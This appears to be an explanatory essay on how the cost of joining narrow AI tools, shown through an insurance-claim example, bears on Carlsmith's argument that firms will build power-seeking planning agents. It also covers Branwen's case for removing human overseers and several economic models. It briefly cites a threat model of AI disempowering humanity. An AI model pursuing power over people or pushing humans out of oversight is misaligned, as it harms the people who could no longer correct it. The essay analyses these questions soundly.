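# Integration and coordination costs as a limit on combining narrow AI tools

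## Narrow tools, whole workflows and the cost of joining them

A narrow AI tool is a system built or used for one bounded kind of task, such as reading forms, translating text or estimating the damage to a car. Many of these tools do their task well. But customers and employers mostly pay for results that require several tasks in a sensible order, with checks along the way and a change of plan when something unexpected happens. Someone has to join the tools together to produce those results.

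The cost of joining narrow tools matters to the debate over AI risk. If the cost is high, developers have a strong commercial reason to build AI systems that plan across a whole job, which are the systems that worry many AI safety researchers most. If it is low, firms could automate most work with bounded systems, as the engineer Eric Drexler proposes in a model called comprehensive AI services. In that model, AI systems can also supply coordination as a service.

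Standard economic models of automation leave out how tasks are joined. They treat production as a set of independent tasks, each assessed separately for whether a machine can do it. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, object that such models ignore the order of the work and the way firms group tasks into jobs. They build their own model from steps, the smallest units of work that a firm can give to a person or an AI system. A workflow is an ordered set of steps that together produce something a customer or employer will pay for. A hand-off happens whenever work passes from one worker or system to the next.

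### A claim in five steps

Take a home insurance claim. A customer's kitchen floods, and she asks her insurer to pay for the repairs. The insurer has to

1. read the claim, including the photographs and invoices that come with it;
2. check the policy, to see whether it was in force and covers this kind of loss;
3. estimate the damage;
4. draft the settlement;
5. pay and write to the customer.

Insurers already have AI tools for steps like these. *For People. For Pets. For Trust*, a March 2026 account by the German insurance group Allianz, describes the first two for simple claims. Optical character recognition extracts the details from an invoice, and AI models compare the invoice date and policy number with the insurer's records. Descriptions of the human job list similar steps. *Claims Adjusters, Examiners, & Investigators*, a profile on the US government careers site My Next Move, includes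 examining claim forms to determine coverage, analyzing what an investigation has found, and paying claims within a set level of authority. The work a claims handler does between the steps is harder to list.

Suppose the customer writes that a pipe burst on 3 March, but the plumber noted on the attached invoice that the joint had been leaking for months. Her policy covers a sudden escape of water and excludes slow seepage. A form-reading tool can extract the date and the amount correctly. A policy-checking tool that receives the category "burst pipe" correctly returns "covered". The estimating tool prices a new floor from the photographs, and the drafting tool writes a courteous letter offering that sum. Each tool has met its own standard, but the insurer is about to pay a claim that its policy excludes.

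A good handler would probably have stopped at page four. She would have remembered the plumber's remark as she read the policy, noticed that the two documents disagreed, and put off the estimate until she had phoned the plumber. In another claim, she might bring a later step forward. A family that can't live in its house may need money for a hotel before anyone has priced the damage.

No single-step tool does this, and making one more accurate would not help, because the contradiction is between two documents and the tool receives only one of them. A tool that outputs only a repair estimate also cannot indicate that the estimate should wait. An engineer can pass the invoice on to the policy checker, or add a tool that compares the two documents. Allianz has done something close to this with its Insurance Copilot, launched in 2024 for car claims in Austria. The Copilot compares the claim with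 invoices and descriptions of the incident and highlights discrepancies. It also selects which of its functions to use for a given question, whereas older systems followed a hard-coded sequence. Software can therefore take over some of the work between steps, but the handler still asks the questions, verifies the answers and makes the decision.

In that arrangement the handler is the coordinator, the person or system that assigns steps to tools and combines their results. A program with fixed rules or an AI system can also fill the role. An agent is an AI system that makes and carries out plans toward an objective, using a model of the world. An agent coordinating the flooded kitchen claim would keep track of all of it, decide what to do next and revise that decision when it learned of the plumber's remark.

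How much of the work a person sees depends on where the checks fall. Demirer and colleagues distinguish three kinds of steps. A person does manual steps without AI. In augmented steps, AI does the work and a person verifies the output. In automated steps, the output goes into the next step unchecked. Their example is a data scientist who defines a business question, fetches data, builds an analysis, drafts a report and presents it. If she asks an AI system for the report and the system also fetches and analyzes the data, she checks only the report. They call an unbroken run of AI steps with a human check at the end a chain. A chain would be hazardous in the kitchen case because a handler who checks only the draft settlement sees a clean letter with no trace of page four.

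### Costs paid once and costs paid on every claim

Joining tools costs money in two ways. Integration cost is the one-time cost of building the connections, matching data formats, granting permissions, testing, and redesigning the work around the combined tools. Coordination cost is the running cost of ordering the steps, passing context between them, checking results, and handling exceptions, which an insurer pays on every claim. A large insurer can spread the integration cost over millions of claims, so that it adds very little to each one. Higher volume reduces the coordination cost per claim much less, because each claim needs its own checks.

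A small Allianz project in Australia illustrates both. Since July 2025, a system named Nemo has handled home insurance claims below 500 Australian dollars for food that spoils when a storm cuts the power. Allianz's *How Agentic AI Is Transforming Insurance Claims Processing* describes seven parts. A planner starts the workflow. Four other parts check the coverage, confirm that a weather event matches the claim, look for signs of fraud and work out the payout. Another monitors data security, and the last writes a summary of all the decisions. A person reads the summary and decides whether to pay. Allianz calls all seven parts agents, as is common in the industry, but the part that looks up the weather is a narrow tool in the sense used above. Nemo as a whole is a composed system because its builders assembled it from separate parts with specified roles and interfaces.

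The integration cost was the work of building the system, which took under 100 days for one kind of small claim in one country. Calendar time is a rough measure, since it leaves out how many people worked on it. The coordination cost includes three of the system's seven parts, the planner, the security monitor and the auditor, which do no step of the claim and only run and watch the other parts. The human decision adds to that cost, for a claim that may be worth 250 dollars. Allianz reports that the automated part takes less than five minutes and that the whole claim now takes between a few hours and a day, down from four days or more. Most of the remaining time must therefore fall after the AI has finished, presumably in the wait for a person and in the payment itself.

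An insurer can choose to spend less on checking. Allianz processed 49.7% of its German pet insurance claims in 2025 with no person involved, and its system sends uncertain cases to a human expert. Whether this is wise depends on how well the system's uncertainty tracks its errors. In the kitchen example, there was no reason for any tool to flag its output as uncertain.

The two costs are harder to separate in practice than in the definitions. Allianz had to retune the Copilot for each new line of insurance because motor, property and health claims differ so much, and scanned documents in health claims were still causing problems in early 2025. An integration cost that recurs with every new product, and perhaps with every change to a form, starts to resemble a running cost.

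Firms faced a version of this problem long before AI. Demirer and colleagues point out that a firm which gives one worker more of the workflow must pay for a wider range of skills, while a firm which divides the work among specialists spends more on hand-offs. AI can remove the skilled part of a step, which makes a broad job cheaper to fill, but it can also make each hand-off cheaper, so they do not predict whether jobs will become broader or narrower. Choosing between one general AI system and several specialized ones involves a similar trade-off, and the better choice is no more obvious.

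### The premise in dispute

These costs matter for AI safety because of an argument in Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). The argument has six premises and ends with AI systems permanently disempowering humanity by 2070, which Carlsmith considered about 5% likely, and later more than 10%. The first premise is that it will become possible and affordable to build AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research or persuasion. They are agents that make plans. They also have strategic awareness, meaning that the models they use for planning represent fairly accurately what would follow from gaining power over people. The second premise is that there will be strong incentives to build and deploy such systems once they are possible.

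Carlsmith listed several reasons to doubt the second premise. Many tasks, such as translating a text or classifying proteins, seem to need neither planning nor strategic awareness, and perhaps all the tasks that matter will be like this. Specialization is efficient, as it is in a factory, and a highly specialized system may have less need of either property. Most AI systems in 2021 lacked one or both, which might indicate what kind of system will matter most economically, although Carlsmith granted that this partly reflected what developers could build then. Developers might also avoid planning systems because they are dangerous or might deserve moral concern. Carlsmith still thought there would likely be incentives to build systems with both properties, chiefly because planning is so useful, but wrote that it would be "a substantial source of comfort" to be wrong about that.

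The cost of connecting tools determines how far the doubts about tasks and specialization extend from single steps to whole workflows. Reading a form and pricing a floor need no planning. If connecting tools is cheap, an insurer can buy the best one for each step and process the whole claim without building anything that plans in Carlsmith's sense. If it is very expensive, the insurer may do better with a single system that is slightly worse at every step but carries the plumber's remark from the first step to the fourth without a purpose-built connection. Carlsmith acknowledges the difficulty later in the same work, noting that specialized systems can be harder to coordinate and that people like having one personal assistant rather than separate ones for email, scheduling and travel.

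The doubts about danger and moral status are different, because whether they are sound doesn't depend on how hard it is to join narrow tools. But the harder the tools are to join, the more a cautious firm gives up by avoiding agents.

Even very high joining costs would support only part of the premise. An agent that handles a claim from start to finish has to plan, but it is much less clear that it has to accurately understand what it could do with more power over people. Planning can exist without strategic awareness. Carlsmith's example is AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, which plans its moves with a model that covers only the board.

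The doubt based on the systems of 2021 has held up least well, since the leading systems of late 2026 are general models that already work as agents. The open question is how work is divided among agents, composed systems, and people using tools.

People still do much of the coordinating in insurance claims. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Claims Adjusters, Appraisers, Examiners, and Investigators*, the United States had 389,700 jobs in these occupations in 2025, and the bureau expects the number to fall by only 6% by 2035. State Farm, a large American insurer, plans to add about 3,000 people to its claims workforce during 2027, an increase of about 10%, according to Insurance Journal's *State Farm to Increase Claims Workforce by 3,000* (2026). But postings for entry-level adjusters have halved since early 2024, according to Rodriguez's *Entry-level adjuster hiring falls as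 insurers turn to AI* (2026). That would fit a pattern in which tools handle the simple claims and experienced people handle the exceptions, but insurers also cut junior hiring for other reasons, and we can't tell from headcounts who is doing the coordinating.

TechSpot's *Claims adjusters say AI is making the insurance process harder, not easier* (2026) reports on an analysis by the jobs site Glassdoor, which found that 98% of claims adjusters' reviews that mentioned AI were negative, the highest rate of any occupation it looked at. Employees with a grievance are more likely to mention AI in a review, so the figure is weak evidence of how adjusters feel on average.

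Insurers are meanwhile moving toward agents. In January 2026 Allianz announced that it was developing agents with the AI company Anthropic to run multi-step workflows in motor and health insurance, from the first documents to claims processing. Under the plan, employees will take over sensitive and very complex cases.

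## The case for agents that plan across the whole workflow

Allianz's announced plan for motor and health claims is the kind of decision Carlsmith expected firms to make. Carlsmith gave three reasons for expecting it and put the most weight on usefulness, since many jobs people want AI to do seem to require planning, or at least to go much better with it. In *Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*, a talk from March 2022, Carlsmith named running companies, helping to design policy and serving as a personal assistant, all of which are long, whole workflows.

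### Why planning is useful

Carlsmith regards choosing actions by their predicted outcomes as a very powerful and general way to get a particular result, especially in complex, unfamiliar settings that leave little room for trial and error. People pursue many of their most valuable goals in such settings. A company has to create a product and sell it at a profit, and a laboratory has to design an experiment and make it work. If AI systems can't choose actions by their predicted outcomes, Carlsmith writes, the scope of what they can do seems, at least naively, "severely restricted".

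Splitting the work into smaller pieces helps less than one might hope, because many of the pieces also require planning. Carlsmith's examples include gathering and combining information, communicating with the people involved, and allocating resources. In the flooded kitchen claim, the plumber's note on page four makes it worth phoning someone, so a reading step that seemed suited to a narrow tool like a form reader also involves planning whom to phone and what to ask.

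A system that pursues a business or political objective has to deal with other people, understand what is going on and recognize its options. Firms and governments that want AI to do this well therefore also have a reason to give it strategic awareness, meaning a world model that includes real-world power. Confining AI to giving advice would not remove the incentive to build planners, because even a system that only makes forecasts might do better if it planned which data to gather and which lines of reasoning to pursue.

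The condition about trial and error matters a good deal in insurance. A large insurer sees the same kinds of claim repeatedly, so its staff can find a sequence of steps that nearly always works, write it into software and correct it when it fails. A claim for spoiled food, for example, doesn't require planning. The case for planning is much stronger for claims that don't resemble earlier ones, which Allianz still sends to a person. We can't infer from Carlsmith's argument how much of a workflow's value lies in its unusual cases.

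Carlsmith also acknowledges that arguments of this type seem to him to have a "quite poor" track record. People who make them infer that a machine will need some ability to do a task because humans use that ability to do it. Before 2021, one might have expected that writing complex code or playing the strategy game StarCraft would take high-level planning, yet it was unclear whether the AI systems that did these things planned at all. Self-driving cars managed without much big-picture understanding, and squirrels bury nuts for the winter, presumably without a model of it.

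Five years later, coding systems now take on jobs that would occupy a skilled person for a day or more. They typically write a plan, run the code and revise the plan when a test fails. Developers who wanted longer jobs done ended up with systems that plan, though that doesn't prove the jobs require planning.

Carlsmith also concedes that a set of modules, none of which plans, might together do a chief executive's planning. People could do some of the sub-tasks and so keep a check on the system. But as the AI parts become faster and more sophisticated, people increasingly slow the system down, and Carlsmith thinks it plausible that firms will be pressured to remove them. Carlsmith concludes that the work we want from AI plausibly contains many "strategically-aware agentic planning shaped holes". Leaving them unfilled would reduce the risk but also make AI much less useful.

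Carlsmith's other two reasons apply even if no job needs a planner. The first is that building a planner may be a cheaper way to automate jobs. Carlsmith sees a similar incentive to make flammable tables if flammable wood is the cheapest material and buyers don't care whether a table is flammable. To automate jobs one by one, developers need training data for each, and they may not have enough for most useful tasks. It may be cheaper to train one system that can learn a new task from very few examples, and the best way to get such a system may be to train a planner with a broad picture of the world and then adapt it. An insurer that bought it would get a planner even for the steps that need no planning, and might also save on integration. The second, more speculative reason is that planning might arise as a byproduct of training a system hard enough on something else.

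### The cost of waiting for a person

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, makes the commercial case more bluntly in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay written in 2016 and revised for years afterward. Branwen was replying to a safety proposal by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Karnofsky suggested that advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which scores routes and shows the driver the best one. In Karnofsky's terms, a tool and an agent both calculate which action would do best by some measure, but a tool displays the answer for a person to use or ignore, while an agent carries out the action.

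A tool in this sense can cover any range of subjects, as long as a person takes the actions. But a narrow tool can act with nobody watching, as Allianz's software does when it settles a German pet claim. Branwen's argument is therefore mainly about whether firms will keep a person in the loop. It applies to the cost of joining narrow tools only to the extent that a person joins them.

The economic half of the essay rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If a step takes 10% of the total time, eliminating it saves only 10%, and as other steps get faster, the ones that engineers can't speed up come to take most of the time. In Branwen's example of high-frequency trading, if a human overseer accounts for half of the delay in each decision, improving the algorithm can at most double the speed of the whole process. As the algorithm improves, the firm gains more by removing the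 overseer. Eventually it may do better with an AI system that is inferior in many respects but doesn't have to wait for a human.

Allianz's spoiled-food claims in Australia fit this pattern. If a claim takes four hours, making the AI system infinitely fast would save less than five minutes, or about 2%. But small delays don't cost these customers money, and if most of the wait is a queue, Allianz could shorten it by hiring another reviewer. Delay is decisive in trading and often in war, but in ordinary office work the reviewer's wage probably matters more, especially for small claims.

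Branwen also argues that people eventually make the results worse. In "advanced chess", people play with the help of chess programs. Grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. Later players, not all of them grandmasters, mostly picked among moves that several programs suggested. By around 2007, according to Branwen, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as a misclick, and the human contribution has since shrunk largely to preparing openings. Branwen sees similar signs elsewhere. People who nearly always accept the machine's answer, such as drivers who follow their GPS, lose the skill to correct it.

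Chess players could find this out because every game ends in a clear result. An insurer that pays the flooded kitchen claim may never learn that its policy excluded the damage, so it can't easily tell whether its reviewers only slow the process down or are the only thing protecting it. Branwen acknowledges the danger of removing them. A trading firm can't stay profitable with many people in the loop, so when something goes wrong, as it did at Knight Capital, losses can mount before anyone has worked out the problem.

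Branwen still expects firms to accept that danger, because autonomous agents are "what we and the free market want". People want directions only so they can reach their destination. Branwen writes that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow adoption, "but the pressure will always be there."

### Choosing what to look up and learn

Branwen gives more weight to the argument that agents will also be more intelligent than tools. An agent can always decline to act and simply serve as a tool, so the best agent should do at least as well as the best tool, and better wherever acting helps. Branwen calls this a trivial proof but states two assumptions. The agent needs enough data to learn when acting is pointless, and it has to operate long enough to make up for any losses from its experiments.

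Acting helps even a system that only answers questions, because some information is far more useful than the rest. Suppose a system has to learn the temperature at which a machine part fails. If it receives test results at random temperatures, it needs a number of tests roughly proportional to 1/ε to reduce its error to a fraction ε of the range. If it can choose each temperature, it can test the midpoint of the remaining range and halve that range each time, which takes about log₂(1/ε) tests. For an error of 1%, it needs about 7 tests instead of on the order of 100. Branwen cites this improvement as a known result for a toy problem. The gain on real problems is usually smaller and harder to calculate.

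Branwen finds the same advantage at every level of a neural network. A network can choose which parts of an input to focus on, how long to compute and when to consult an outside memory. During training, software can choose the next examples and the size of each adjustment, and other software can search for a better network design. At the outermost level, a system can act on its surroundings and learn from the result. AlphaGo reached professional strength by imitating human games and became superhuman by playing against itself, which let it explore positions absent from the human games in its data. Branwen grants that such systems are harder to build, may need much more computation to train and don't always use data more efficiently. But Branwen thinks they eventually perform better, and that the gap should widen as hardware improves and tasks become harder and more valuable.

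Much of this is agency only in a very thin sense. A network that focuses on the total at the bottom of an invoice has made a selection, but it has no plan for the claim and no model of what will happen to the customer. Carlsmith's definition includes agents that plan only their own computation, but it still requires planning. By Branwen's broader standard, even the most ordinary form reader in an insurer's software has some agency, but worries about AI seeking power don't depend on systems like that.

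The argument is much stronger where a system can get information it lacks. However well a form reader reads, it can't learn from the file how long the kitchen joint had been leaking. A system that could notice the gap and phone the plumber would reach a better answer starting from the same file. Engineers can give a narrow tool a fixed rule for this, such as asking for a second document whenever a date is missing. But a rule only covers gaps that somebody foresaw, and the value of a phone call depends on what the insurer already knows and what it would do with each possible reply. Deciding whether to call means weighing these factors, which is planning in Carlsmith's sense.

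### Static models and the agents built on them

The computer scientist Boaz Barak accepts that agents are useful but disputes where their intelligence comes from. In *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”* (2023), on the blog Windows on Theory, he compares a language model to a forklift. A weak person with a forklift can lift more than a champion weightlifter, so it makes sense to treat strength as a property of the whole system. Similarly, a model trained to predict the next piece of text can supply intelligence to its user without being an agent itself. The user may be a person or an AI agent, which developers can make from the same model with further training or suitable instructions.

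When readers raised Branwen's essay, Barak answered that tools and agents specialize more than they compete. He estimated that 99.9% of the training computation for systems such as GPT-3.5 goes into plain prediction, with a light adapter on top to turn the predictor into a chatbot. Prediction gets this share because developers can train a model on a fixed collection of text through trillions of small adjustments, which would be impossible if the model had to take an action each time and wait for the world to respond. An insurer's outcomes arrive especially slowly, since a disputed claim can take months to settle.

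This is a serious objection to the claim that acting is the main source of intelligence, but a much weaker one to the claim that firms will deploy agents. A stock-trading agent built on a static model is still an agent, wherever its intelligence came from. Barak said that agents have their uses, that people need not always stay in the loop, and that restricting AI to tools might not bring the same economic benefits.

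If most of an agent's intelligence comes from a model that many others can use, Barak expects many agents with competing objectives to be more likely than a single dominant one, though not necessarily safer. A follow-up on Windows on Theory (2023) adds that a malicious agent would have no automatic advantage in intelligence, because everybody else could use the same "intelligence engine".

Barak also acknowledges in the follow-up that the weak point of this picture is its assumption that models learn from static data. In chess and Go, they eventually learned from games they generated themselves. Since 2023, developers have put much more computation into reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task and receives a reward, so the 99.9% figure describes an earlier generation of models. Self-generated practice works best where a computer can check the result, as it can in Go and often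 in programming. A computer can't check in the same way whether the plumber in an insurance claim was right, so Barak's account of where the intelligence comes from may hold up longer for that kind of work.

### A price for the human bottleneck

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a report for the research organization RAND, models two imaginary economies that can be compared to estimate how much an economy would lose by keeping AI as a tool. In Tool World, AI consists of narrow systems that only assist people. In Agent World, AI systems work on their own at least as well as people do, and the economy can create more of them by investing in computers. Sytsma treats the two as extremes, not forecasts, and assumes that the safety problems have been solved in Agent World.

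Output in Tool World follows a standard formula:

Y = K^0.35 × (A × H)^0.65

Here K is physical capital, A is the level of technology and H is the number of human workers. In Agent World, Sytsma replaces H with H + ωN, where N is the number of AI agents and ω is the number of human workers each agent equals, between 1 and 10. If there were as many agents as people and each equaled one person, the labor force would double, and output would rise by about 57% with capital and technology unchanged. N grows with the stock of computing hardware. After a takeoff year between 2026 and 2030, N can grow faster as hardware gets cheaper.

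Technology improves through research, which becomes harder as knowledge accumulates. In Tool World, AI raises each human researcher's output by 10% to 90%. In Agent World, AI systems do research themselves, and each does the work of 1 to 20 human researchers.

Nobody knows most of these quantities, so Sytsma used a Monte Carlo simulation. It ran the model 1,000 times, each time with a random value for every uncertain quantity drawn from a set range, and calculated both economies year by year from 2025 to 2045. The range for the number of agents that a unit of hardware can support spans a factor of 1,000, and the range for the share of output that the economy invests in computing is 0.3% to 10%.

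| | Mean growth per year | Median growth per year | Mean output in 2045 (no AI = 1) | Mean output in 2045 (Tool World = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 | |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 | 1.00 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 | 3.55 |

Agent World grows faster than Tool World by a mean of 3.8 percentage points a year and a median of 2.6. Sytsma describes the resulting gap in output variously as three times, 3.6 times and nearly four times. In 2045, Agent World's output is 3.55 times that of Tool World and 3.68 times that of an economy with no AI.

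Both ratios are averages over all the runs, and a few extreme runs raise them a great deal. Growing at 4.6% a year instead of 2.0% for twenty years makes an economy about 1.65 times as large, so in a typical run Agent World ends up roughly two-thirds richer than Tool World. That is still a very large gain, but far less than 3.55 times. In some runs Agent World ends up several orders of magnitude richer, and a single run with a ratio of 1,000 would add a full point to the average.

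In about 2% of runs, Tool World grows faster than Agent World, by around 0.1 percentage points a year. This happens when the agents are inefficient and the economy has too little hardware to run many of them. It is presumably possible because Sytsma's research equation for Agent World leaves out the boost that tools give to human researchers. In a real economy with weak agents, people would keep using the tools.

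As Sytsma points out, it is no surprise that Agent World nearly always wins. The model "explicitly defines Tool World as bottlenecked by the human population growth rate", and it removes that limit in Agent World. The simulation therefore estimates how much the human bottleneck would hold Tool World back if tools could never get around it, but it provides no evidence that they couldn't.

Sytsma finds that the largest gains come only when agents make up 90% or more of the research workforce, and takes this as a sign that partial adoption captures only a fraction of the benefit. This finding calls for similar caution, because much of the threshold may reflect how many agents there are rather than the remaining people holding them back. If one agent does as much research as one human, a workforce that is half agents does twice the research that its humans would do alone, and one that is 90%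 agents does ten times as much.

Shenk (2026), in *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy*, reports published estimates of AI's contribution to annual growth over the next decade that range from 0.1% to 30%. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) quotes a survey in which economists and AI experts predicted that, if AI progressed extremely rapidly by 2030, growth would be 3.5% a year by 2050, well below Agent World's 5.8%. The survey's respondents may well have expected a shortage of some human skills to limit what agents could do, whereas Sytsma rules this out by assuming that agents are perfect substitutes for people.

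Sytsma also estimates that bringing the takeoff forward by one year is worth about 60% of a year's output in the median run. Safety or other benefits worth between 1.2 and 2.8 years of output would justify staying in Tool World until 2045, which Sytsma considers a fairly low bar when the risk is human extinction. These estimates are for a whole economy, while Carlsmith's premise is about the incentives of the firms that build and use AI, which would receive only part of the gain and bear only part of the risk.

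The main difficulty for the question of joining narrow tools is that Tool World's systems are both narrow and unable to work without people, but the equations represent only the second limitation. An economy that ran on thousands of narrow services, coordinated by software without human involvement, would count as Agent World, because N measures how much human labor the AI replaces, not how the AI is organized.

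The model also leaves out coordination costs between agents, which Sytsma lists among the reasons it may overstate growth. Three of the seven parts of Allianz's food-claim system only run and monitor the others. If a similar share of all AI agents did nothing but coordinate, the useful workforce would be a little over half of N. That reduction would be small compared with Sytsma's ranges for the number and productivity of agents, which are far wider than a factor of two. A cost that grew faster than the number of agents would matter more, because it could cancel much of the benefit of adding more of them.

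## The O-ring and bottleneck arguments

Sytsma's equations add up labor regardless of which steps it goes into. In a real workflow, one badly done step can waste good work on all the others. Michael Kremer built a model of this in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993), and economists now use versions of it to predict how AI will affect jobs and growth. The name comes from the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 because its O-rings, rubber seals between two parts, had become brittle in record cold and leaked (Conversable Economist, *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least*, 2026).

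### Multiplying quality

In Kremer's model a product passes through n steps, with one worker at each, and expected output is

Y = k^α × (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ) × n × B

Here qᵢ is the quality of step i, the average share of the product's full value that remains after the step. A quality of 0.9 can mean that the step always reduces the product's value by a tenth, or that it ruins one product in ten and leaves the others intact. B is output per worker when every step is perfect and the firm has one unit of capital. The amount of capital is k, and α, a number between 0 and 1, determines how much extra capital raises output.

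If qᵢ rises slightly and everything else stays fixed, output rises by that increase times k^α × n × B, times the qualities of all the other steps. An improvement to one step therefore adds more when the other steps are better. The derivative ∂Y/∂qᵢ is Y/qᵢ, and its derivative with respect to another step's quality, qⱼ, is Y/(qᵢqⱼ), which is always positive.

Suppose each of the five steps in an insurance claim has quality 0.9. The quality of the whole claim is the product, 0.9⁵, or 0.59. Better tools that raise four of the steps to 0.99 bring it to 0.86, and raising the fifth as well brings it to 0.95. That last improvement adds 8.6 percentage points, but it would have added only 5.9 if the insurer had made it first, while the other steps were still at 0.9. Each improvement raises output by 10%, but the last is worth more money because a bad step now spoils a claim that is otherwise nearly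 sound.

The economist David Autor applied the O-ring argument to people in 2015. When automation makes some steps more reliable, cheaper or faster, he wrote, "this increases the value of the remaining human links" (quoted in *Artificial Intelligence and work*, a 2022 review of social science research).

Kremer used the same property to explain why skilled people tend to work together. Suppose two firms each have two steps, with one worker per step, and the four available workers include two of quality 0.9 and two of quality 0.5. If the two better workers join one firm and the other two join the second, total output is 0.81 + 0.25 = 1.06. If each firm gets one of each, the total is 0.90. An insurer with four excellent tools should likewise be willing to pay more for an excellent fifth than an insurer with four mediocre ones would be.

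### Five specialists or one generalist

Because the reliabilities of the steps multiply, small differences in reliability at each step have a large effect on the final result, which favors narrow tools as long as they are more reliable. Five specialist tools that are each 0.99 reliable complete a five-step task with probability 0.95, while a general system that is 0.95 reliable at every step completes it with probability 0.77. Over twenty steps, the probabilities fall to 0.82 and 0.36.

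But Kremer's formula has no separate term for losses between steps, which is where the flooded kitchen claim went wrong. One way to include them is to give each hand-off its own quality, as if it were another step. A five-step process has four hand-offs. If the general system loses nothing between steps, the specialists stay ahead only if each hand-off preserves at least 95% of the claim's value. If the general system improves to 0.98 per step, that threshold rises to 98.7%.

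So the specialists' advantage is quite sensitive to how good the general system is. Before choosing, an insurer would need to measure both the quality gap at each step and the loss at each hand-off. The hand-off loss is harder to measure because no single tool's accuracy figures include it.

### Moving a worker's time to the remaining steps

In Kremer's model, each worker performs one step, whereas in *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026), one worker divides a fixed amount of time among several steps. When machines take over some steps, the worker spends the freed time on the others.

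The economist Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, describes a model in which a job has n tasks and output is the product of their qualities. If the worker spends hₛ hours on a task, its quality is a × hₛ, where a is the worker's productivity. The worker's hours across all tasks add up to h. For any task, the firm can instead pay r to rent a machine that does the task at a fixed quality θ and takes none of the worker's time.

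Without machines the best plan is to spend h/n hours on each task, so output is

(a × h/n)ⁿ

With machines on k of the tasks, the worker has h/(n − k) hours for each of the others, and output is

θᵏ × (a × h/(n − k))ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Comparing the two shows that automation raises output when

θ > (a × h/n) × ((n − k)/n)^((n − k)/k)

The first factor on the right is the quality the worker used to achieve. The second is less than 1 as long as the worker keeps at least one task. A machine can therefore do a task worse than the worker did and still raise output, because the worker does the remaining tasks better. Imas calls this the focus effect.

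A hypothetical claims handler has a 40-hour week and a job with five steps. Machines can do each step exactly as well as she did when she had eight hours for it.

| Steps automated | Her hours on each remaining step | Output (no machines = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 10 | 2.44 |
| 2 | 13.3 | 4.63 |
| 3 | 20 | 6.25 |
| 4 | 40 | 5.00 |
| 5 | none left | 1.00 |

The sizes of these gains are not realistic estimates, because the formula lets quality rise in proportion to hours without limit, so a handler with twice the time does a step twice as well. If a quality of 1 means perfect, a handler who already works at 0.9 has little room to improve. Giving one step to a machine of quality 0.9 could then raise the claim from 0.59 to 0.90 at most, a factor of 1.5 instead of 2.44.

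The pattern in the table is more useful than the sizes of the numbers. Gans and Goldfarb's first result is that automating one task changes the return to automating others, so judging tasks one at a time gives the wrong answer. The first machine adds 1.44 to output, the second adds 2.19, the third adds 1.62 and the fourth reduces it by 1.25. An insurer that tested a form reader alone would learn little about its value alongside a policy checker.

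Gans and Goldfarb also find that firms may have to adopt machines in bundles, even when the machines improve smoothly. Suppose each machine costs 1.5 to rent, in units of the handler's old output, and works at 95% of her old quality. With one machine, the firm has 0.82 left after rent, less than the 1.00 it had before. With two, it has 1.18. A firm that keeps its handler will rent no machines until quality reaches about 93%, then rent two at once. This weakens the case that firms can assemble a workflow gradually from narrow tools that each pay for themselves. It doesn't settle who should supply the bundle, since an insurer could rent two narrow tools together or one system that does both steps.

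The third result is that labor income can rise under partial automation, because automation increases the value of the remaining bottlenecks, which are steps or tasks whose slow or poor performance limits total output. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that the usual indices of exposure to AI, which add up the risk to each task, will overstate job losses when tasks depend on one another.

The standard example is radiology. In his slides *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), the Stanford economist Charles Jones recalls that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that we should stop training radiologists. There are now more of them, and they earn more. Jones explains that radiologists do more than read scans, and that automating even 75% of a job's tasks can raise wages. Growing demand for scans could produce the same pattern, so the example is suggestive at best. There is also some evidence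 from job advertisements, which Bessen, Denk and Meng use in *The Remainder Effect* (2022) to argue that automation increases employers' demand for detailed skills that strongly affect pay.

It also matters which tasks disappear. The Economic Innovation Group's *The Last Ten Per Cent* describes work by David Autor and Neil Thompson on whether automation removes the more or less expert part of an occupation. Losing the task of typing up invoices affects a claims handler differently from losing the task of judging coverage. Higher pay per handler also needn't mean more handlers. Imas points out that employment depends on how much more customers buy when the price falls. Cheaper claims handling doesn't cause more kitchen floods, so an insurer whose staff settle twice as many claims may well employ fewer people.

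### The last task in a job

At the bottom of the table, two incentives conflict. Once machines do four steps, the handler can spend her whole week on the fifth and, in the model, does it five times as well as before. Giving that step to a machine that only matched her old quality would cut output by 80%. The quality a machine needs to replace her therefore rises as more of her other steps are automated.

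But automating a job's last remaining task also saves the worker's whole wage. Imas imagines a firm that must spend $10 million to automate a task, including the cost of connecting the software to its other systems. The firm still needs the worker if they have 19 other tasks, but can replace them if this is the only task left. Imas therefore worries more about truck drivers, whose job consists of a few core tasks, than about management consultants, even though exposure indices rank consultants as more exposed.

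A commenter on Imas's essay inferred that firms would automate these jobs abruptly. Firms would hold back while many tasks remained, and workers would become steadily more valuable until somebody automated the last task. This seems plausible where the integration cost is large and a firm pays it once per job. If tools are cheap to connect, a firm can profit from each one as it arrives and has less reason to wait.

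### Weak links in the whole economy

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply similar reasoning to economic growth. In their model, the economy combines the outputs of many tasks, Y₁, Y₂ and so on, according to

Y = (Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + Y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …)^(σ/(σ−1))

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is close to 0, production needs tasks in fixed proportions, as a car needs one engine and four wheels. Demirer and colleagues assume fixed proportions in their model of chains. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 as their main value for σ.

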